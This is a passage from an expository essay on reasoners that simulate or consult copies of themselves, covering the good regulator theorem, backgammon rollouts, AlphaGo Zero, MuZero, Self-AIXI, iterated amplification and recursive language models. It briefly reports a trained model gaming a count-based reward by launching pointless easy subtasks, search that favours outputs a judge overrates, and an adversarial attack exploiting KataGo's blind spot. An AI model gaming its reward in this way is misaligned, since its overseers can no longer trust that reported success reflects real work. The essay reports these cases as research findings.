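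Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain, so far as it succeeds as an efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. Their theorem is much weaker than the claim that intelligent systems need world models, though many people have since cited it as proof of that claim.

The theorem covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, although its title refers to every good regulator. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), by Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues, makes this criticism and notes that two bloggers had made it before. The original theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the exact state of the system, which animals and robots almost never do. Predictable outcomes can also be bad, since a railway signal that always showed the wrong colour would have an entropy of zero.

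The word "model" is also misleading, because the theorem only shows that the regulator's action depends on the state. That makes the regulator a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Nobody could use the railway signal to predict where the cow will go next or to try out a new timetable.

Virgo and colleagues proved a new version of the good regulator theorem that applies to every good regulator and allows for incomplete information. It shows that an outside observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives new information. But the model these beliefs form may be trivial, and it is part of the observer's interpretation rather than something stored inside the regulator. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) takes up the still difficult question of how to tell whether a cell or a mechanical control system contains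 a real model of its world.

The theorem supports part of the reply, because it shows that a very good regulator can ignore every difference that doesn't affect its choice of action. But it concerns a regulator's relation to the system it controls, and doesn't imply that the regulator must model itself. It also doesn't provide a way to find out which differences are safe to ignore. In the railway example, I could merge the train, the cow and the tree only because I already knew the right signal for each.

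### Whether anyone can model a mind well enough

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reject the reply altogether. They argue that machines will never match human intelligence, or even the general intelligence of a crow:

1. The only way to build a machine with human-level general intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
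3. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, and nobody can build adequate predictive models of complex systems.
4. Therefore a machine with human-level general intelligence is impossible.

They add that an intelligence explosion would require such a machine, so it is impossible too. They mean that both are impossible for mathematical reasons, however much computers improve.

Their account of complex systems directly challenges the gas analogy. The gas laws work because the motions of countless molecules average out. They say that in a complex system, averaging destroys information that matters, and that the next step can depend on a long history instead of just the last step or two. They argue that the errors in any approximate model would therefore grow exponentially.

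In his review of the book, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith never prove the impossibility they claim. They show that current mathematical methods fail and cite eminent physicists who doubted that better ones would come, but they give no proof like Turing's that no program can decide which programs stop. A textbook on complex systems that they rely on even describes such systems as algorithmic.

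Rapaport also argues that a model doesn't have to be perfect. Human drivers make mistakes, so a self-driving car doesn't have to be perfect to drive as well as they do. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. He suggests that thought may even require leaving things out, because a mind that attended to everything could never act. In an example he borrows from the physicist Frank Wilczek, a description of every atom in a hot-air balloon would contain far more information than the pilot needs, and most of it would get in the way.

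Rapaport is right that the book contains no proof of impossibility. The point about growing errors is also weaker than it looks, because predicting a particular brain is harder than producing a working one. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that brains are probably chaotic, so an emulation would soon diverge from the original. They require only that it behave as the original might have behaved under the same random disturbances. Similarly, a climate model can produce realistic weather for Paris without predicting the weather there on a particular day ten years from now.

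Later developments have also weakened the first premise. Landgrebe and Smith devote a section to arguing that conversation machines are "doomed to fail", but language models trained on text now converse fluently on most subjects, and their developers built them without emulating a brain. One can still doubt that these systems understand what they are saying, as Rapaport did of ChatGPT. Rapaport himself argues that a partial model of the mind may be enough, but he doesn't identify one that is.

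### Finding out which parts matter

The balloon example shows the main difficulty with the reply. A pilot can ignore the atoms because physicists have already worked out that temperature, pressure and volume are what matter. Anyone who wants to copy only the critical aspects of reasoning has to know which aspects are critical, and that may require the understanding of the mind that is in dispute.

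According to Sandberg and Bostrom, less detailed brain emulations need much less computing power but far more understanding. Simulating molecules takes basic mechanics and an enormous computer, whereas simulating thought without neurons requires knowing how thought works. Even a detailed emulation requires some knowledge of how the brain functions, because someone has to decide which data the scan should collect.

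In the thread *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a commenter pointed out that running the brain's algorithms directly would take much less computing power than simulating the brain, just as running a program takes less than simulating the silicon in the chip. The original poster replied, also correctly, that nobody knows what the brain's algorithms are.

The difficulty is not necessarily fatal, because people often learn what matters by experiment and may not need to understand the whole mind first. For example, Robert Boyle published his law relating the pressure and volume of a gas in 1662, long before scientists agreed that gases consist of molecules.

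An emulated person could remove one kind of detail from a copy of themselves, such as the exact concentration of each neurotransmitter, and compare that copy's answers with an intact copy's. If the answers were just as good over enough problems, that detail probably wouldn't be critical for problems of that kind. After many such tests, they might have a much smaller and faster version of themselves, without any theory of why it works. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulation to develop roughly this way, with early versions including more detail than later ones because nobody will yet know what is safe to leave out.

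This approach needs a working emulation first, but learning systems can do without one. MuZero, a game-playing program, learns a model that keeps only what helps it choose moves, and AI laboratories test ideas on small models before they train large ones.

All of these methods depend on the tests. If a detail matters only for problems that nobody thought to include, it will seem safe to remove. This is a particular danger for a reasoner trying to improve itself, because it will want to solve problems that it can't solve yet and so can't easily use as tests. The engineers who developed cochlear implants concentrated on speech, and many users noticed that detail was missing when they listened to music.

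## Game-playing programs that simulate their own future moves

Board games make it easy to test a reasoner on problems it can't yet solve well, because anyone can tell from the rules who won, however strong or weak the players are. Since the 1990s, programs for backgammon, chess and Go have simulated their own play to choose better moves than they otherwise would have. They are the clearest case of a reasoner that reasons better by simulating itself, and a short theorem explains why this works.

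In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that an exhaustive search of chess would cover about 10^120 positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). A program can therefore examine only a tiny sample of possible games, and the moves it usually plays are a good guide to which games are worth examining.

### Rollouts in backgammon

To judge a backgammon position, players sometimes play it out to the end many times with different dice, which they call a rollout. Galperin (1994), in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, presented rollouts as a way for a program to improve its moves during play. Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, then tested them on programs of very different strengths. Each program has an ordinary policy that picks moves quickly, which they call the base player. With rollouts,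 it chooses a move like this:

1. List the legal moves. There are about 20 on average.
2. Make one of them in simulation, then play the rest of the game with random dice, using the base player to choose the moves for both sides.
3. Repeat this many times and average the results.
4. Do the same for the other legal moves, and play the one with the best average.

Suppose the base player prefers move A, but it wins 48% of 1,000 simulated games that begin with A and 55% of 1,000 that begin with B. The standard error of a win rate p over n games is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.6 percentage points here, and the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 2.2 points. The 7-point gap is about three standard errors. If the moves were equally good, B would come out that far ahead by luck less than once in a thousand tries, so the program switches to B. With only 100 games for each move,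 the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, and the gap could easily be luck.

A backgammon game is worth one to three points, and Tesauro and Galperin report that competing moves often differ by only about 0.01 points, a difference that takes 10,000 or more simulated games per move to detect. To reduce the computation, they dropped moves that were clearly worse than the best one, or so close to it that the choice hardly mattered. Even so, the base player had to make about a million decisions for every move the program played, which took IBM supercomputers a few seconds.

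The table below shows the average points per game that three simple neural networks scored against TD-Gammon, Tesauro's program, which plays at a strong advanced level even without looking ahead.

| Base player | Without rollouts | With rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly a human beginner | −0.65 | −0.02 |
| A weak intermediate player | −0.52 | −0.01 |
| A better intermediate player | −0.32 | +0.04 |

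Rollouts raised a beginner-level program nearly to the level of a strong advanced player. The network did not change, and the program used no knowledge of backgammon beyond the rules and what the network already contained.

The quality of the base player still matters. On 800 test positions, a player that moved at random lost an average of 0.330 points per move through its mistakes. Rollouts cut this to 0.131, but the beginner's network lost only 0.067 without rollouts.

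TD-Gammon was too slow to play out whole games, so Tesauro and Galperin had it simulate seven steps and then estimate the outcome. Its average loss fell from 0.0120 to 0.0018 points, or to 0.0027 in a faster version. They guessed that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006. They acknowledge that TD-Gammon may have looked better than it was because it had also supplied the data for grading the moves. A smaller network that hadn't supplied this data improved nearly as much, from 0.0152 to 0.0032.

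### The policy improvement theorem

Rollouts carry out one round of policy iteration, a method Ronald Howard published in 1960. Howard proved that each round produces a better policy unless the current one is already the best possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the example of a problem with 50 situations and 50 possible actions in each, where policy iteration finds the best of about 10^85 policies in a handful of rounds.

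The policy improvement theorem explains why. Write v(s) for the average result from situation s if a player follows policy π to the end. Write q(s, a) for the average result if the player takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. Now let π′ be another policy. If

q(s, π′(s)) ≥ v(s) in every situation s,

then π′ does at least as well as π from every situation.

In other words, if it never hurts to deviate from your policy once, it never hurts to deviate every time. An informal proof goes as follows:

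1. Let π′ choose the next move and π choose all the others. By assumption, the average result is at least as good as before.
2. Now let π′ choose the next two moves. After the first, the game is in some new situation, and the assumption applies there too. So letting π′ choose again can't make the average result worse.
3. Continue in this way. Every game ends eventually, so after enough steps π′ is choosing all the moves, and no step along the way has made the average result worse.

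A rollout player meets the condition if its estimates are accurate, because it picks the action with the highest q from candidates that include the move π would have made.

The gain can be much larger than the one estimated from the simulations. The survey uses the example of a manager who must decide each period whether to keep or replace a bus engine. A low-mileage engine earns 1 per period and has a 50% chance of becoming a high-mileage engine, which earns 0.2. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and provides a low-mileage one for the next period. Each period of delay reduces the value of a payment by 10%.

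A manager who never replaces engines can expect 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 from a high-mileage engine and about 3.45 from a low-mileage one. Replacing a high-mileage engine once and never again is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 3.45, or about 2.61. This is more than 2, so by the theorem the manager should always replace high-mileage engines. Starting with a high-mileage engine, this new policy is worth 4.31, the most that any policy can achieve. The manager found it by simulating a future in which they stop replacing engines after the first replacement, even though they will actually keep replacing them.

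The theorem guarantees an improvement only against an opponent who plays like the base player, because the backgammon rollouts use the base player for both sides. TD-Gammon played differently, so the theorem doesn't cover the results against it. It also doesn't guarantee an improvement of any particular size, and Tesauro and Galperin were surprised by how much their programs improved. If a simulation stops early and relies on an estimate, as TD-Gammon's did, a bad estimate can make the choice of move worse.

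### Why the program doesn't just repeat itself

The argument against self-simulation holds if the program simulates its own choice of move, because it would pick A again. Rollouts instead estimate how the game tends to go after A and after B. The way the base player chooses moves determines those results, but it can't compute them without playing the games.

The argument is correct that self-simulation takes longer. The program beats its base player because it makes about a million times as many decisions for each move.

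It also simulates only part of itself, since the players in its simulations use a faster method than rollouts to choose their moves. If they used rollouts, each of a million simulated decisions would require a million more. At 100,000 decisions per second, the speed Tesauro and Galperin aimed for, a single move would take almost four months. If the players in those further simulations also used rollouts, and so on, the calculation would never end.

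The stand-in can be any policy the program can run, not only its own, because the theorem holds for all of them. The program's own policy is usually the best player that is fast enough to run a million times.

### AlphaGo Zero

After one round of rollouts, the next step is to simulate the improved player and improve it again, which would take four months. Training a fast network to make the moves that the slow search found avoids that calculation, because the next round can start from those moves with no extra computation per simulation. Researchers call this distillation.

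AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, works this way. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network that looks at a Go position and produces two outputs. One is a probability p for each possible move, and the other is an estimate v of who will win. The network starts with random settings, and training then repeats the following loop:

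1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 short simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position. At every step it picks the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average estimate from earlier simulations of that move. U is larger for moves that the network considers likely and smaller for moves that the search has already tried many times.
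3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the line. The program then plays a move, favouring those that the search tried most often.
4. When the game is over, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to the search's choices and v moves closer to the actual result.
6. The adjusted network guides the next round of searches.

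Silver and colleagues describe the search as a "policy improvement operator", because it usually selects much stronger moves than the network alone.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. A network of the same design that learned from human games was better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

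A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 with search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Without search, the same network had a rating of 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against itself with search.

The network had nevertheless learned a good deal from the searches. Without any lookahead, its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors.

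AlphaGo Zero shows how much skill a closed system can gain when it starts with only the rules. DeepMind (2017) described the program as "its own teacher". Each simulated step runs the network once, not the full search, so each round of training takes about the same amount of compute however strong the program has become.

Whether this is recursive self-improvement depends on what counts as the improver. A better network makes the search better, and a better search produces better training data. But the learning algorithm and the design of the network stay the same throughout, as in Yampolskiy's example of the genetic algorithm. Two of the changes that Silver and colleagues made to the design added about 600 Elo points each, but AlphaGo Zero had no means of making such changes to itself.

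### MuZero

AlphaGo Zero needs the rules of Go to run its simulations. Its successor MuZero learns a model of the game instead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built the model from three parts:

- One part turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video game screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
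- Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The last takes a hidden state and predicts the value of the position and the policy, meaning which actions the program's own search would favour there.

Training compares the model's predictions, up to five steps ahead, with the rewards, results and search choices that actually occurred. It does not require the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

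MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero and is given the rules of each game. MuZero also set new records for both mean and median score across 57 Atari video games.

MuZero illustrates the reply that a model needs to copy only the critical aspects of what it represents. It learned which features of a game were critical during training, which kept the ones that helped it predict rewards, values and moves. Those features are critical only for playing that game well. Because the model predicts the program's own choices, it contains a self-model, an internal representation that a reasoner uses to predict its own behaviour.

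Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested whether MuZero played better when it searched longer with its learned model. In Go, MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move. Its play kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search, and it did as well as a program with a perfect simulator. In the Atari games, more search helped only up to about 100 simulations per move, after which scores stayed level or fell slightly. They suggest this was because the Atari models were less accurate. MuZero also played these games well with a single simulation, which amounts to no search, so the network had probably already learned most of what it could from searching.

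### Self-AIXI

All these programs alternate between simulating themselves and learning from the result. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) studied whether this process leads an idealised agent all the way to the best possible behaviour or can get stuck.

The starting point is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and plans by searching through all possible futures. No computer could run it, but theorists use it as a standard of ideal decision-making.

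Catt and colleagues replaced the exhaustive planning with self-prediction and called the result Self-AIXI. The agent keeps a large collection of policies, each of which is a hypothesis about how the agent itself behaves. Whenever it takes an action a after a history h, it updates the weight of each policy π by Bayes' rule:

new weight of π = old weight of π × π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability π gave the action, and ζ(a | h) is the weighted average of these probabilities over the collection. Policies that predicted the action well gain weight.

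Self-AIXI chooses an action by working out how well each option would turn out if it took that option now and afterwards behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the best option, which is the same one-step improvement that a rollout makes. The agent then uses this action as new evidence about its own behaviour, so its self-prediction comes to include the improvement, and the next improvement builds on that updated prediction.

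The main theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, the expected gap between Self-AIXI's performance and AIXI's shrinks to zero. The proof has three steps:

1. If the collection includes Self-AIXI's own policy, its predictions about itself become accurate over time.
2. Self-AIXI always takes the best single action given those predictions. Once they are accurate, changing one action can therefore gain it at most some small amount β.
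3. An agent that can gain so little by changing one action is close to optimal. It falls short of the best possible result by less than β/(1 − γ(1 + α)), where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later.

The number α limits how much further from optimal the agent may be after its least favourable action than after the actions it usually takes. If γ is 0.9, the proof works only if the shortfall after the least favourable action is less than about 11% larger than the usual shortfall. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases, but they haven't proved it.

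They also leave open which interesting collections of hypotheses contain Self-AIXI's own policy. A program can contain its own source code, but Self-AIXI must include itself among the hypotheses it weighs. A collection broad enough to cover every environment makes the agent as impossible to run as AIXI. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to learn how the world works, which self-prediction alone doesn't ensure.

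A small experiment by Catt and colleagues helps separate the benefit of self-prediction from the benefit of search. They compared two programs that each ran 500 simulations per decision. One simulated random actions, and the other simulated the actions it predicted it would take. Self-prediction did better on three of the five tasks and made little difference on the other two. In a maze, for example, it raised the average reward from −1.0 to 1.08.

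This suggests that predicting its own actions in a simulation helps a program more than choosing them at random. However, the results come from a single run of 10,000 steps on each task. Predicting an action also takes more computation than choosing one at random, so the random program might have caught up with equal computing time.

### Where the gains stop

In a full rollout, the program simulates a game to the end and scores it by the rules. AlphaGo Zero's simulations usually stop earlier, and its network estimates who will win from that point, but the network learns to make these estimates from finished games scored by the rules. Both methods therefore tie the program's evaluation of a move to the results of finished games, either directly or through training.

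Without that check, more search can lead to worse moves. A program that picks the move with the highest estimate tends to favour moves that its model overrates, and a longer search gives it more chances to find them. This may partly explain why extra search didn't help MuZero at Atari.

Self-play can also leave blind spots, because a program learns little about positions it never reaches. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned mainly from self-play. The attacker won more than 90% of its games by getting KataGo to misjudge large circular groups of stones, a weakness that self-play had done little to correct. Human players were able to copy the strategy.

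Computing time also limits simulation. Checking every line of play 25 moves deep, with 20 options at each move, would mean examining about 3 × 10^32 lines, even ignoring the dice. Playing out 10,000 games of that length for each of 20 possible moves takes about 5 million decisions. This is practical only because a simulated game of backgammon is short and a simple network can choose a move in a fraction of a millisecond.

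### Search in open-ended reasoning

Unlike a game, most reasoning has no rules that determine whether it succeeded. A language model working on a problem can treat each piece of text as a move and simulate many continuations, but it also needs a way to tell which was best.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried AlphaGo-style search while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and listed it among the unsuccessful attempts in its January 2025 paper. The researchers divided answers into smaller steps and searched over them. They attributed the failure partly to the number of possible continuations, which is far larger in text than in a board game. When they limited that number, the model could get stuck on poor solutions. They also found it hard to train a network to evaluate unfinished answers. Search could still improve answers when a good evaluation network already existed, but the researchers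 did not get the model to keep improving through its own searches. They had more success training the model on its own complete answers.

Formal mathematics is more like a board game. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Its training method was based on AlphaZero's. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, though people first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days of computation.

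These projects differed in their models, budgets and methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. But the pattern fits the policy improvement theorem, which assumes that the program can measure how well each simulated future turns out. Lean can do this for a finished proof by accepting or rejecting it. For a business plan or an essay, the program has to rely on its own estimate or another model's, and a longer search may only find the plan or essay that the judge overrates most.

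Catt and colleagues suggest that large language models could serve as the self-predictor in a practical version of Self-AIXI. They note that the guarantees would no longer apply if a black-box predictor replaced Bayesian inference. Such a system would still need a reward to determine which of its predicted futures was better.

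## Reasoners that hand subquestions to copies of themselves

A game-playing program simulates itself to see how a game might go. A reasoner can also use copies of itself to divide up its work. It splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy, and combines the answers. Each copy works on a different question, so it doesn't repeat the original's thinking.

### A person who can consult copies of himself

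The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised version of this in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the example of comparing two designs for a transit system. Suppose a town asks Hugh whether to build a tram line or a fast bus route. With invented figures, two levels of copies might work like this:

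1. Hugh asks one copy which option costs less over 30 years, and another whether each option could carry enough passengers.
2. The copy working on cost asks two more copies about construction and running costs. They answer that the tram would cost 400 million to build and 10 million a year to run, and the buses 100 million and 15 million. The totals are 700 million and 550 million, so this copy tells Hugh that the buses are 150 million cheaper.
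3. The copy working on passengers asks two more copies about demand and capacity. It learns that 3,000 people an hour would travel at the busiest time, and that the tram could carry 5,000 and the buses 2,500. It tells Hugh that only the tram could cope.
4. Hugh decides whether the extra capacity is worth 150 million.

Each of the seven answers in the tree took one short piece of work. Hugh never looked at a construction estimate, but he did make the value judgement at the end.

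An emulated person could consult copies in this way, but Hugh can't. A commenter, cousin_it, objected that many different machines might satisfy the definition, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh passes a question on unchanged and repeats whatever he hears back, any answer fits the definition. Limiting the number of levels solves this, as it did for Cutland's self-simulating program, because the copies at the bottom have to answer by themselves.

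### Iterated amplification

Christiano and his co-authors proposed replacing the copies of Hugh with a machine learning model that gradually learns to do their job. They call the method iterated amplification:

1. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, X. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this step the amplification operator.
2. X trains on the results, so that it learns to give at once the answers that the person and the copies reached together.
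3. The improved X takes the place of the old copies, and the process repeats.

At first X answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once X has learned those answers, the person can split slightly harder questions into parts that X can handle, and X learns the answers to those too. If the person split each question among only ten copies of X and X learned perfectly, X would match a tree of 1,111,111 people after seven rounds.

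This is distillation. A better X improves the team, which is then used to train a better X, while the person stays the same. The loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's, but it has no game rules to determine what counts as a good answer. That depends on how the person splits questions and combines the results.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, with a short hand-written program in place of the person. In one problem, X is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The program splits "Where is item 5 after 40 shuffles?" into two subquestions. The first is where item 5 is after 20 shuffles. If the answer is position 12, the second is where an item that starts in position 12 is after 20 more.

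X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though with about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the researchers chose problems they already knew how to split, and they acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world problems.

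### Whether every problem divides

Supporters of these methods hold that enough short, ordinary steps can add up to reasoning that no single copy could do. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove a version of this in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, showing that any problem a computer can solve divides into subtasks that each need only a small working memory.

A computation is a long series of simple steps, so a copy can answer "What is in memory cell 12 after step 1,000?" by asking other copies about a few cells after step 999. Each copy has to hold the original problem, a step number and a cell number, and numbering even a billion steps takes at most ten digits.

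The theorem's tree may need exponentially many levels, and the copies may repeat the same work many times. The argument also starts from a program that already solves the problem, so it doesn't help anyone find one.

Critics argue that some insights don't divide into short, independent steps. Suppose 30 people each read one chapter of a detective story and report anything suspicious. If a remark in chapter 3 matters only because of something in chapter 20, neither chapter's reader will report it. Supporters can reply that someone should compare every pair of chapters, which takes 435 comparisons. But if the solution depends on three chapters at once, there are 4,060 combinations to check, while a reader who knew the whole book might notice the connection immediately.

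Christiano and colleagues accept that solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. In their method, X learns only from the final answers, so it may find a more holistic way to reach them. But the team has to reach those answers first, at least some of the time.

### How errors grow

Critics also point out that errors multiply. With ten subquestions at each of two levels, a tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 answers. If each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake spoils the whole, the chance that the final answer is right is

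0.99^111 ≈ 0.33.

A third level brings the total to 1,111 answers and the chance of success down to about 1 in 70,000.

Repetition recovers much of the lost accuracy. Suppose three copies answer each question and the majority answer is used. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, which happens about 0.03% of the time, so the 111-answer tree is right about 97% of the time for three times the work. But this assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, and copies of the same reasoner will often make the same mistake. If half of each copy's mistakes are shared by all three, the tree is right only about 57% of the time.

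Checking answers can also help, especially when it is easier than answering, as with a sudoku. If a checker catches nine mistakes in ten and asks for a new answer whenever it catches one, the tree is right about 89% of the time. A checker that is itself a copy may miss the mistakes it would have made. When a model invents its own subtasks, there is no list of correct answers to check against. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) proposes that the model write down the criteria for success before a copy starts work, so that it can't adjust them to fit the result.

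The figure of one third suits a proof or a long calculation but is too pessimistic for many practical questions. For example, an error of 20 million in one of Hugh's estimates wouldn't change his choice. The same arithmetic applies to a single reasoner who takes 111 steps in a row, although someone who can see all the steps may notice when two of them conflict.

### Experiments with people

The non-profit Ought tested the idea on people. Its *Factored Cognition* defines the term as breaking down sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks.

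In an experiment that Ought reported in 2020, researchers wrote arguments of one to five steps for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments this short.

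In a relay experiment from around the same time, programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical puzzles and left notes for whoever came next. They solved some of the puzzles. Neither experiment showed that people with such limited views could do better than one person with time to work on the whole problem.

### Language models that call themselves

Language models are easier to copy than people, and there is a practical reason to divide work among the copies. A model's context window limits how much text it can process at once, and its answers often get worse long before the window is full. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a window of 272,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 words.

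In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long text outside the model, in a Python session. At first, the model sees little more than the text's length and first few words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call a model on each piece. Because the calls can run in a loop, a few lines of code can launch thousands of them.

They tested this on four tasks. One has questions about large collections of code, and another requires combining facts from 1,000 documents. OOLONG has questions about the overall make-up of a long list, so the model has to classify nearly every entry. OOLONG-Pairs has questions about pairs of entries, like the pairs of chapters in the detective story. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question where they report one. The summarising agent condenses what it has read whenever its window fills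 up.

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Summarising agent | Code without copies | Code with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 ($0.57) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
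| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the model and searching it with code. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better still on both when it could read the text from a file. The copies made a bigger difference on the OOLONG tasks, where code alone can't classify the entries. GPT-5 passed the pieces to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, so these weren't exact copies.

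Letting the copies make copies of their own had mixed results. With up to three levels of calls, GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58.0 to 76.0. But with two levels, Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 to 26.0. The researchers blame the model's frequent coding errors, which also affected the deeper calls.

In a small replication with other models, *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) found that using copies could make a model slower and less accurate on an easy task. Without copies, DeepSeek v3.2 found a phrase hidden in a long text 20 times out of 20, in an average of 3.6 seconds. It succeeded 17 times with one level of copies and 14 times with two levels, which took almost six minutes per question. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG without copies and 60.0 with them. Wang ran each test once on only 20 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the extra time is hard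 to dispute.

### Memory, parallel work and fresh attention

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a small model to decide when to call copies of itself. They rewarded each copy for completing its own task and, in some experiments, added a bonus based on the share of its subtasks that succeeded. When they based the bonus on the number of successes instead, the model launched many easy, pointless subtasks.

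One test is a crafting game in which making an item requires first making its ingredients. With a context window of 8,000 tokens, a single agent completed 24% of the tasks, and an agent that could hand subtasks to copies of itself completed 95%. With a window large enough for every task, the single agent completed 73% and the agent with copies 96%. Much of the benefit therefore came from extra memory, which a single agent could also get from a larger window. Training may explain some of the remaining gap, since the agent with copies also received feedback on its subtasks.

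Parallel work saves time only if the subtasks don't depend on each other. On the hardest crafting tasks that both agents solved, the agent with copies of itself took nearly three times as many steps as the single agent but finished in 73 seconds, compared with the single agent's 180. In a web research test, each search depended on the one before, and almost none of the copies ran at the same time. The agent with copies answered 40% of the questions and the single agent 24%, but the agent with copies took about 18 times as long on the questions both answered.

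A copy that starts with an empty window also can't be distracted by earlier work. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models to reason in separate windows and others to do the same reasoning in a single window. With enough data, the single-window models caught up on problems like those in training, but they failed on somewhat longer problems, where the models with separate windows stayed accurate. A model that sees everything can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier number that happened to match the answer during training.

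Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, measured the effect of handing work to copies. Their model, RLM-27B, solved the test tasks 97.5% of the time when given one at a time. If doing four in a row added no difficulty, it would solve all four about 90% of the time. It did so 55% of the time when it worked through them in one growing record. A hint to use copies lowered this to 47%, but training the model to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy raised it to 78%.

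### Knowledge that no copy has

Hugh's copies know only what he knows, so if he doesn't know what a tram costs, asking a thousand of them won't help. They can use that knowledge to work out consequences he would never have had time to reach. But new facts have to come from outside, as Mahoney's result about closed systems implies. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the splitting program could look up basic facts about each problem, such as where a single shuffle moves an item.

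A model that hands subquestions to copies of itself also needs to know how to divide a problem, and so far much of that knowledge has come from outside the model. On a set of long reasoning problems, the recursive version of GPT-5.2 scored 50.6 by itself and 65.6 when Zhang, Kraska and Khattab gave it hints about how to split the problems. In mathematics it scored 5.6 without the hints, compared with 26.0 for GPT-5.2 without copies.

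RLM-27B was trained with help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which worked out how to split each kind of task and designed practice problems to match. Training on worked examples that followed Claude's suggestions raised the average score across eight tests from 46.1 to 58.5, with about half as many tokens. Trial and error on the same problems, without the suggestions, raised it to 52.9. A model can therefore learn some of this skill from its own attempts, at least when suitable problems have been chosen for it.

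One of Wang's examples shows how an answer can go wrong when the copies lack a fact they need. The task was to find the "magic numbers" mentioned in a document. With two levels of copies, DeepSeek answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which came from the model's training and had nothing to do with the document.

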